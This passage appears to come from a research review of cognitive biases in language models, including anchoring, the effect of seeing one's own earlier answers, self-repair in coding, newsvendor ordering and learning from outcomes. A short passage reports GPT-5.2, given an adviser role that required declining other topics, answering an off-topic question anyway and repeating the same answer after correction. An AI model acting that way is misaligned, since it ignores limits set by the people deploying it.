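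Two studies have traced how models process anchors supplied by someone else. In one, Huang and colleagues disrupted Llama 3.1 8B's processing of ten anchored questions, then restored its internal state at one token and layer at a time to see which restorations recovered the original answer. Restoring the anchor's tokens, or the words "higher" and "lower" in the question, helped only before the middle layers. Restoring the model's own reply to the comparison question had little effect. This suggests that the anchoring came from the supplied number rather than from a tendency to stay consistent with the first reply, though ten questions and one model are thin evidence.

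*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* studies four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number, or the same sentence with a row of X's replacing the number. The researchers looked for the smallest set of connections between components that accounts for the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model favors the correct option over the anchor's option. Connections explained this difference much better than individual components did, so there is no single "anchoring head" to remove.

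The low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and the connections found with one worked almost as well for the other. Connections transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%.

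Like Armstrong's, these studies found that further training changes how the model uses the information, and that Llama uses it in earlier layers than Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, later tokens read the earlier answer mostly between layers 4 and 20 of 32, and the slot-machine number also has its effect in early layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, later tokens read the answer between layers 15 and 27 of 28, and the number also has its effect in later layers.

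That match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Llama may move all kinds of information between tokens earlier than Qwen does. A better test would be to ablate Armstrong's direction during the slot-machine task. If the direction encodes only yes or no, the anchoring should remain.

### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim that a preference for early information, anchoring and sensitivity to order are mathematically unavoidable in language models. Their three theorems draw on these assumptions:

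- Attention is never negative, and at least one token pays some attention to an earlier one.
- No token can attend to later tokens, a restriction called causal masking.
- The output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

For the first theorem, which concerns early information, Wu and colleagues add up the attention each position receives from itself and everything after it. Their proof that earlier positions always receive more works only if later tokens attend equally to the positions being compared. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them in a single layer, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 and the last only 1/3. But if the second token attends only to itself, and the third divides its attention equally between the second and itself, the first receives 1 and the second 1.5, although both assumptions about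 attention still hold. The part of the theorem that remains is that some change of order changes the output, which follows almost directly from the third assumption.

Causal masking favours early text, but other parts of the network counteract this. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates how much each position influences the final token when attention is spread evenly. With one layer, all positions have equal influence. With two, early text also influences the final token through later tokens that attend to it, so text a tenth of the way through has about 22 times the influence of text nine tenths of the way through.

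That calculation leaves out the residual connections, which pass each token's own state from layer to layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that these connections favour recent text, as do many methods of encoding each token's position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that such methods partly offset the advantage of early text. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped pattern, with text in the middle having the least influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the calculation by Herasimchyk and colleagues came much closer to the measured influence of each token than one based on attention alone.

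Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, placing an anchor in each of eight sentences in turn. Earlier anchors had more effect, and a smooth decline with position accounted for 89% of the variation. These results come from short prompts and old models, and AMEL found no such difference between one-sided verdicts placed early in a history and those placed late.

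In an experiment with 289 people, anchors also had more effect when they came before background information than after it. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their published averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, which is above that range.

The second theorem states that an answer always contains some information about an anchor that precedes the question. Its proof shows at most that the anchor reaches the model's internal state, and later layers could cancel its effect. Wu and colleagues also estimate that, for a typical model, the answer contains at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor. This is impossible in an ordinary anchoring experiment, where the anchor is either high or low with equal probability and so carries only ln 2, or 0.69, nats.

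Even if the theorem held, it would show that an earlier answer influences a later one, but not in which direction. That falls short of anchoring, which Wu and colleagues define as an estimate that rises with an irrelevant anchor. The three versions of Qwen3-4B in the table all use causal masking, yet the share of positive couplings falls from 74% to 12%, and a different system prompt brings it back up to 81%. Causal masking lets the model use an earlier answer when it produces a later one, but doesn't determine how the model uses it.

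Influence from earlier text is not a fault in itself. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats text in the context as evidence that updates a model's beliefs, and direct changes to the model's internal state as another way to shift them. A mathematical version of this idea predicted how Llama 3.1 8B responded when context and internal changes were combined. The mathematics doesn't specify how much weight an earlier answer deserves.

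The third theorem concerns how many runs it takes to remove the effects of order by averaging. Removing them exactly means averaging over every possible order, which takes *n*! runs for *n* items, or about 2.4 billion billion for the seller's twenty. By the theorem's formula, averaging over 2,500 random orders would reduce the typical error to one percentage point or less. Another remedy, pricing each item in a fresh context, takes only twenty runs.

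## Does a model stick to its own answer when it returns to the same question?

If a model prices a lamp at £40 and the seller replies that a friend put it at £90, the model can make two opposite errors. It can keep a wrong price because that price is already in the conversation, or drop a right one because someone disagreed. Counting how often the model changes its answer can't separate these errors from good judgment without a benchmark for how much weight the friend's estimate deserves.

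Without new information, the model can reasonably repeat the £40 price, but its earlier answer alone shouldn't make it more confident in that price.

### A first answer, visible or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and the model got about three quarters right. The experimenters then gave Gemma advice that they said came from a second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%, and asked for a final answer. They had invented the second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx" in the conversation,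 which wouldn't work with people because they remember what they have just said.

When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Without advice, it never switched if the answer was visible and, judging by the published averages, switched roughly 12% of the time if it was hidden. The difference without advice is not a fault, because two independent answers will sometimes differ.

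Confidence is more revealing. Kumaran and colleagues took it from the probabilities the model gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions, and compared it with the value from Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first choice is *c*, and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the new confidence should be

*c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)*

If a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so the model should keep its answer but with less confidence. The table shows how far the final confidence in the first choice was above or below the Bayesian value.

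| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Seeing its own answer made each model too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. Contrary advice made each model far too doubtful when its answer was hidden. In the two Gemma models, these errors nearly cancelled when they occurred together, so confidence was close to the benchmark. In GPT-4o, the advice had the stronger effect, and the model switched 84% of the time even with its own answer in view. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024 whose probabilities were not available, behaved more like Gemma, switching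 36% of the time with its answer visible and 82% with it hidden.

By Bayes' rule, a judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77, even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time. The threshold was 0.92 for advisers who were right 60% of the time and 0.96 for those who were right 70% of the time.

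Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are oversensitive to contradiction in particular. In the hidden condition, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. But that prompt left out the model's first answer, so nothing in it showed that the advice was contrary. Overweighting all advice would also produce this kind of asymmetry, because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. For example, if a model is 80% confident and gives double weight to advice from someone who is right 80% of the time, contrary advice lowers its confidence to 20% instead of 50%, which is twice the proper change. Supporting advice raises it to 98.5% instead of 94%, which is only 1.3 times the proper change. Overweighting all advice could therefore explain much of the asymmetry.

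### Does it matter who gave the answer?

Kumaran and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of authorship, which the experiments with supplied anchors could not do. When they told Gemma 3 12B that the visible answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy, the pull toward that answer disappeared. The model switched 33% of the time when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

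Another model's answer should carry more weight than Gemma's own, not less, because it may draw on information that Gemma lacks.

Simple copying doesn't explain the pull either. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters planted the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when the visible answer was right. It therefore kept the wrong answer in a quarter of the trials, on a task it otherwise did perfectly. The pull also doesn't depend on the kind of judgment, according to *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which tested 19 models and found that their evaluations may favour options they had chosen earlier.

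Newer models working as search agents gave a different result. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, questions about fictional people and events and a tool for searching a small set of documents. In one experiment, the agent began with a record of ten failed search steps. Compared with an equally long record of neutral steps, this made eight of the nine models tested less likely to move to a productive line of search. The drop was between 4 and 17 points in seven of them and 64 points in Qwen3-Next. Describing the failed steps as the agent's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference.

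The two findings can both be true. Most of the agents changed course in the great majority of trials even after ten wasted steps, so authorship could make little difference. The record also contained searches rather than a stated answer, and a model may be less likely to stick to a search than to a conclusion.

Xiao and Yu also compared starting hypotheses from the user with the agent's own. The agent had to find out who wrote a fictional set of tables. The user either gave no opinion, named the wrong person and asked the agent to check, or named the right one. In a fourth version, the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable data. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The agent's own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects.

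Xiao and Yu warn that the user's hypotheses and the agent's own differ in content and correctness, so the comparison doesn't establish that models trust users more than themselves. The user's wrong candidate had as many supporting documents as the right one. An agent guessing the author of a work that doesn't exist has no evidence to guide it, and any name it invents is unlikely to appear in the documents. A fair comparison would test the same name both as the user's hypothesis and as the agent's.

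The traces show several ways a model can keep a wrong idea. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol found evidence against the user's suggestion less often, by 56 and 41 points. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened fewer of the documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened them but still gave some wrong answers. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 11, so the instruction won't help every model.

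### Does confidence build up over a conversation?

If seeing its own answer once makes a model more confident, explaining that answer over several rounds might make it more confident still. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted this before testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 150 factual, technical and open-ended questions. In the first condition, the model answered once. In the second, it answered and then received four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain its reasoning. In the third, it answered the same question in five fresh contexts. To save money, Harshavardhan asked each model only 15 of the questions in the second condition, five of each kind.

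The predicted rise did not appear. The table gives the change in stated confidence from the first turn to the fifth, in percentage points.

| Model | All questions | Factual | Technical | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |

Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it went the other way. It comes almost entirely from five open-ended questions and would not remain significant after correcting for testing three models. The other two changes could easily be due to chance.

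The experiment had little power to detect a rise in confidence because the models began at 98% to 100% on factual and technical questions. It's also unclear how Harshavardhan measured the change from the first turn to the fifth, since the method records confidence only once per question, at a random point among the follow-ups.

Harshavardhan sees stronger evidence in the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Gemini's error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 at the first repetition in fresh contexts, but Harshavardhan describes it as flat at about 0.33 through the conversations and proposes that conversation blocks a natural improvement. However, a model in a fresh context has no access to the previous one, so it can't improve by repetition. The detailed figures for the conversations are also not flat: 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333.

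Scoring is a more likely cause. A third of the questions had no single correct answer, and accuracy on those was close to zero, at least for Claude. A model that is nearly certain of every answer but has a third of them marked wrong has a calibration error of about 0.33. If the open-ended answers were marked differently from one repetition to the next, the error would jump even if the model had not changed.

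Another reason not to compare these results directly with Gemma's is that Kumaran and colleagues measured token probabilities, while Harshavardhan asked the models how sure they were. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while reported confidence is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to commit to it. A model's probabilities could therefore shift when it sees its own answer while the confidence it reports stays at 98%.

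### A failed program in view

A test can show that a model's earlier code is wrong. Many coding agents then put the failed program and the test output back in the prompt and ask for a correction. Their developers usually compare this self-repair with a single attempt, so they count any benefit of simply trying again as a benefit of the feedback.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects using three small Qwen2.5-Coder models from 2024 and 378 short Python tasks. Each model attempted each task once and, if it failed, made up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. In blind resampling, it was given only the original task. In the second condition, it was also given its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. The third condition added the failing input with the expected and actual output, and the fourth also asked the model to write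 a diagnosis before trying again. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Failed program and notice | With test output | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

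The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when shown their failed program than when they started again. Adding the test output gave no measurable improvement over the notice alone at any model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

This may be because the models tended to repeat their last program when they could see it. In that case, 33% to 68% of new attempts were nearly identical to the last program, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Average similarity rose by 0.30 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 means identical text. Written diagnosis reduced this repetition somewhat, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling without clearly outperforming it.

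Verma attributes the harm to a model seeing its own output, because adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no effect. But those examples were also the model's own output, taken from its past successes. The failed program differed from them in being a wrong answer to the same task. Another model's failed program might have done as much harm, but Verma didn't test one.

The penalty also appeared in two DeepSeek-Coder models, and across six configurations it shrank as first attempts got better (correlation 0.96). Verma interprets this as the harm from committing to a bad start, but much of the trend reflects how many tasks needed a retry. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed 80% of tasks at first and lost 13.8 points by seeing its own programs, while the 3-billion Qwen model failed 40% and lost 6.9. Both lost about 17 solutions for every 100 failed tasks. The loss per 100 failed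 tasks does fall in the better models, to 11 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7 for the largest Qwen, and that part of the trend supports Verma's account.

### Newer models and more informative feedback

The same comparison gives a different result for recent models. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model solves a task within five attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and some feedback after each failure, and compared this with five independent attempts. In the coding tests, feedback that only reports failure corresponds to Verma's second condition, and feedback that gives test details corresponds to the third.

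| Coding tasks | Model | Five independent attempts | Failure notice | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| MBPP Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
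| HumanEval Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

None of the four models lost more than a point from seeing its failed program. Sonnet gained 17 and 26 points from the failure notice alone. One likely reason is that a strong model tends to interpret a task the same way every time, so independent attempts repeat the same misunderstanding. A rejected program gives the model evidence that this interpretation was wrong.

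Test details helped every model, by 13 to 64 points over independent attempts. Some of that gain probably comes from flaws in the tasks. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 36% of the HumanEval Pro set in five independent attempts, which suggests that the tests required things the instructions left unclear. Yen and colleagues removed 15 tasks whose tests call a function that the prompt never names, and they note that other defects may remain. Showing the model an expected output clears up such problems, and that output came from the same tests that decided success.

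Some models also still copy their earlier answers. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet and Gemini never did. On one of the defective tasks, the feedback included the function name that the tests called. Qwen's fourth attempt mentioned the mismatch and attributed it to a copying error in the task, but kept the old name.

A model can also change its answer and still keep the mistake. GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs and had to decline other topics, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After it was told that it should have declined, it made the same argument in all five attempts and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at events to pet portraits to commissions. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions from four benchmarks, and it judged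 that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. Even revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed on tasks with many requirements, because fixing one thing broke another.

For such tasks, the content of the feedback mattered far more than the sight of the earlier answer. On questions that require specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one:

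- Independent attempts: 36.5%
- Earlier answers with a failure notice: 34.4%
- Earlier answers with a critique by a model that had not seen the grading criteria: 36.8%
- Earlier answers with a critique by a model that had seen them: 73.8%

The first three figures are nearly the same, so seeing the old answer neither helped nor hurt when nobody could say what was wrong with it. The fourth partly reflects how much the critic revealed.

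Yen and colleagues replaced a model's earlier attempts with a summary, and success fell on three of six benchmarks, by 14.4 points on health questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on specialist knowledge. It barely changed on two coding benchmarks and a test of following instructions (+1.8, +0.5 and −0.5). If the earlier attempts had mainly held the model back, hiding them should have helped. But a summary drops details that a revision may need, so these figures combine the loss of useful text with any relief from anchoring.

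### When to keep the earlier attempt

Showing a model its earlier attempt makes sense if the feedback locates the error, most of the attempt is sound, and the model can abandon the rest. A long report with one wrong figure meets the first two conditions, and starting over would risk new errors. A short program built on the wrong idea does not meet the second. A developer can check the third by counting how often the model returns the same answer, as both coding studies did. If it does so often, starting over is safer.

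Blind resampling works only if something can recognise a correct answer when it appears. Tests do this for code, but nothing does it for the lamp's price, so the seller can ask for an estimate in several fresh contexts and average the results.

Advice is harder to handle, because hiding the first answer removed Gemma's overconfidence but left it easily swayed by advice no more accurate than a coin flip. An application can avoid both errors by asking for the model's answer and confidence in a fresh context, without the advice, and then using Bayes' rule outside the model to combine them with the adviser's accuracy. This requires a reasonable estimate of that accuracy, which the seller may not have for a friend's opinion of a lamp.

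## Do models learn from outcomes the way people do?

Suppose a model prices a keyboard at £40 and it sells for £60. This raises three questions: how far the sale moves the model's next price, whether a sale at £20 would have moved it equally far in the other direction, and whether the model's tenth price is more accurate than its first. A model can respond strongly and evenly to sales without continuing to improve. For example, a model that always copies the last sale price adjusts fully whether that price is high or low, but it stops improving after the first sale because it ignores every sale except the latest.

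Models from 2023 and 2024 mostly gave too much weight to the latest outcome, and often didn't improve. Reasoning models tested in 2026 do much better. They can weigh a series of outcomes almost evenly, and over repeated attempts at a game they improve about as much as strong human players. They are still worse than people at choosing what to try next. Whether they weigh good and bad outcomes equally is unclear, since most of the evidence comes from older models.

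### Ordering stock before demand is known

In the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research, a seller orders stock without knowing how many customers will come, and can't return what is left over. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B, all now old. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost 3 francs in the high-margin condition or 9 in the low-margin one. The researchers told the models in the prompt that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

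An extra unit is worth ordering if 12 francs times its chance of selling covers its cost. At a cost of 3 francs, that chance must be at least a quarter, which holds up to about the 225th unit, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, the chance must be at least three quarters, which holds up to about the 75th unit, so the best order is 75.

The models placed orders over 15 rounds and received the actual demand and their profit after each one. The prompt gave the odds and each round's demand was independent, so past demand did not help predict the next round's, and the best learning rate is 0. The human figures in the table come from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

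| | Average order, high margin | Average order, low margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as the pull toward mean demand, about 150, that researchers have long found in people. That fits the high-margin orders, but at the low margin the models ordered more than the mean, which a pull from 75 toward 150 can't fully explain. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the models hardly responded to the margin.

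At the low margin, the expected profit from an order of *q* units is roughly 3*q* − *q*²/50 francs, which is negative for any order above 150. GPT-4's average order would lose about 88 francs a round, while the average human order would earn about 43 and the best possible order about 112.

When demand followed a skewed distribution, GPT-4o's average orders were within 4 units of the best ones. But the best orders there were 165 and 135, so a model that ordered about 150 regardless of the margin would also have looked good.

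### Chasing the last demand

People often move their orders toward the last demand, although it does not affect the next one. The models did this much more than people. The table covers the quarter of rounds in which the previous order had missed demand by the most, and the ranges cover the two sequences in which players faced the margins.

| | Left order unchanged | Moved toward last demand | Moved away |
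|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59–72% | 17–38% | 4–12% |
| GPT-4 | 0–7% | 86–93% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0–8% | 83–100% | 0–8% |
| LLaMA-8B | 0–8% | 69–75% | 17–31% |

People also left more than 60% of their orders unchanged after the smallest misses.

Some movement toward the last demand would occur even without chasing. An unusually high order is more likely to exceed demand, and the next order is likely to be lower simply because the last one was unusual. Orders scattered at random by 20 to 30 units around 150 would move toward the last demand 65% to 73% of the time after large misses. That could explain most of LLaMA-8B's result, but not the other two.

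The prompts may have encouraged the models to chase demand. Each prompt restated the task and reported only the previous round's order, demand and profit, plus the running total. A model therefore saw only one demand figure and had little else to react to, while people could remember earlier rounds.

### After the margin changes

Each player played at both the high and low margins, so Liu and colleagues could check whether behaviour carried over from one to the other. GPT-4 moved toward the last demand 77.5% of the time in its first four high-margin rounds and 80% of the time early in the low-margin phase that followed. They interpret this as a sign that early experience anchors later behaviour, but a model that always chases demand would show similar rates at both margins whatever its early experience.

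The size of the orders is better evidence. The published scores show how far each average order moved from mean demand toward the best order, and they can be converted back into units. GPT-4o's low-margin orders averaged about 158 units when the low-margin phase came first and 179 when it followed the high-margin phase. Its high-margin orders averaged 180 when they came first and 172 when they came second. Carry-over would produce both differences. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference at the low margin and none in the expected direction at the high margin, and LLaMA-8B showed no carry-over.

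The human scores imply that people who started at the low margin ordered about 171 there, nearly as much as GPT-4. Either the human average of 134 describes only people who started at the high margin, or one of the figures is wrong. The gap between people and models at the low margin may therefore be smaller than it looks.

### Learning with and without the formula

Without help, the models didn't learn the right order quantity. In five of the six combinations of model and margin, their orders got further from it over the rounds. GPT-4's low-margin orders were about 11 units further from it in the last round than in the first.

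Liu and colleagues then put the formula for the best order in the prompt. GPT-4o applied it almost at once. In a version where demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, its average orders were within about 1 unit of the best orders, and GPT-4's were within 13 units. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 units at both margins, although the best orders were 1,125 and 975.

The formula didn't always help GPT-4. With demand between 1 and 300, its low-margin orders moved away from the optimum by 1.2 units a round. In one low-margin round, it wrote that the formula gave 225 and that it would order 210 to limit the surplus. The formula gives 75 at that margin, and 225 is the high-margin answer. GPT-4 may have carried over the old answer or used the cost ratio the wrong way round.

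Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, partly because attention favours early or recent text. They didn't test this by changing the architecture or measuring attention, and GPT-4o's success with the formula is evidence against it. Much of the problem seems to have been that the models didn't work out the formula themselves.

The bias isn't universal either. In the newsvendor experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), model agents consistently ordered close to the optimum, while people's orders varied a good deal from round to round. People can leave most orders unchanged and still vary this much if the changes they do make are large. *AIM-Bench* (2025) uses a 20-round version that measures the pull of mean demand and the pull of previous demand separately, which is useful because the two can pull orders in opposite directions.

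### Picking the last winner

The newsvendor knows the odds in advance, but in most studies of learning from experience, people have to discover them. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B 100 times. After each choice, they saw the payoffs of both options.

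In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise. B loses 0.1 a round on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%. On these averages, both people and models seem to give too little weight to a rare loss.

From round to round, however, the models chose the option that had just done better more often than people did. A player who always did this would choose B 90% of the time, because B wins nine rounds in ten. In this task the models' choices agreed with that rule in 81% to 98% of rounds, and people's in 67%. Over all four tasks, the figures were 78% to 91% for the models and 67% for people.

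The models avoided B immediately after a loss of 10, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss, then became gradually warier, as if they expected another one. Earlier research found that this wariness peaks 12 to 15 rounds after the event, which gives a graph of people's choices a wavy shape. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the wave to people searching for patterns, although this task had none.

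People, unlike the models, also tended to switch after any surprise, even one that favoured the choice they had just made. Among people who had chosen A, 58% moved to B after seeing B lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1.

Because the odds in these tasks never changed, the best learning rate would have fallen to about 0.02 by round 50. Always picking the most recent winner is equivalent to a learning rate of 1.

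Not every model followed that rule in every task. In another task, A again paid 0, while B usually lost 1 and occasionally won 10. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4o mini mostly switched whenever its last choice didn't pay. Since neither option usually paid, it kept alternating and chose B 49% of the time. Listing all earlier outcomes in each prompt helped Gemini in some tasks but didn't remove the general preference for recent outcomes.

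Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models trained to predict the next word naturally favour recent text. A simpler possibility is that the models would struggle to average 50 payoffs without writing out intermediate steps, which the instructions prevented by allowing only a one-character reply.

### Do good and bad news count equally?

Researchers test whether a learner treats good and bad news equally by fitting the learning-rate formula with two rates, one for outcomes better than expected and one for outcomes worse than expected. A learner with a higher rate for good news is optimistic. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted both rates to the choices of Claude v1.3, a model from 2023. Claude chose between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos, and each machine paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time.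 The fitted rates were 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad.

With rates like these, one win raises a machine's estimated value most of the way to the full prize, and it takes seven losses in a row to halve that estimate. The estimated payout rate would average 74% for a machine that pays 25% of the time and 96% for one that pays 75% of the time. The better machine still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 22. People also learn more from wins than from losses, but the difference is smaller.

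When Schubert and colleagues also told Claude what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and Claude learned more from bad news about it than from good. In another experiment, the prompt attributed some of the recorded plays to "someone else". Claude's learning rate for its own plays was again higher for good news than for bad (0.35 against 0.08), but a single rate was enough to describe what it learned from the other player. The asymmetry seemed to depend on whether Claude had made the choice, as it does in people.

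The apparent optimism could again be a habit of repeating one's own choices, the explanation Sugawara and Katahira's experiment favoured in people. The same habit could produce the other two results. Staying with a machine after hearing that the other would have paid looks like ignoring that good news. When somebody else played, Claude had no choice of its own to repeat. Schubert and colleagues didn't account for repetition, though they acknowledge that another process might explain the fitted rates.

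The asymmetry may also be useful, since a player who has found a good machine gains little by abandoning it after each loss. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks solely to win as much as possible in such games. These networks earned more than Claude or people did and developed the same asymmetry.

Older models also judged outcomes by comparing them with those shown beside them. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B a record of payouts from eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, then asked them to choose between machines from different pairs. GPT-4 Turbo often chose the higher-paying machine of one pair over the lower-paying machine of another, even when the 
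latter paid $3 more. When the record stated the difference within each pair, Llama-2-70B chose a machine paying about $33 over one paying about $18 in only 6 of 30 runs. People show this bias too. Asking the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing removed the bias.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found an asymmetry in the other direction when models estimated a patient's risk as new evidence arrived. Evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates more than equally strong evidence of improvement, even after allowing for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. The models were forecasting rather than evaluating their own choices, so we would not expect Claude's kind of optimism here. Extra caution may be appropriate in a hospital, but it should affect the treatment decision rather than the risk estimate.

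### High scores with non-human parameters

Some models from the same period did very well on classic tests of learning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, mostly students.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay well each time but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. Over 80 rounds, all five models picked the better decks more often than people did, and four performed nearly as well as standard algorithms for this kind of problem. The models also learned faster than people.

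In the equations fitted to their choices, the models reacted more strongly to outcomes than people did and chose the apparently best deck more consistently. Their fitted "learning rate" was also higher, but in the version of the equations that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, a high rate means that old outcomes keep their influence. It therefore counts against the fixation on the last outcome that Horowitz and Plonsky found. People used the two good decks, which were equally profitable, about equally. Three models preferred the one with rarer penalties, and the other two preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

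In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number and must work out which rule applies. The rule changes without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people. Most of those four models' errors came from applying the old rule after a change, while people made more errors of other kinds. This pattern could reflect stubbornness, or it could equally be a by-product of skill. Even a perfect player usually makes this error once after each unannounced change, so a player who makes few other errors will make mostly this kind.

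The third test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, shows the odds in every round and so involves little learning. People bet more when the odds were better. Most of the models bet about the same amount whatever the odds, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their score each time.

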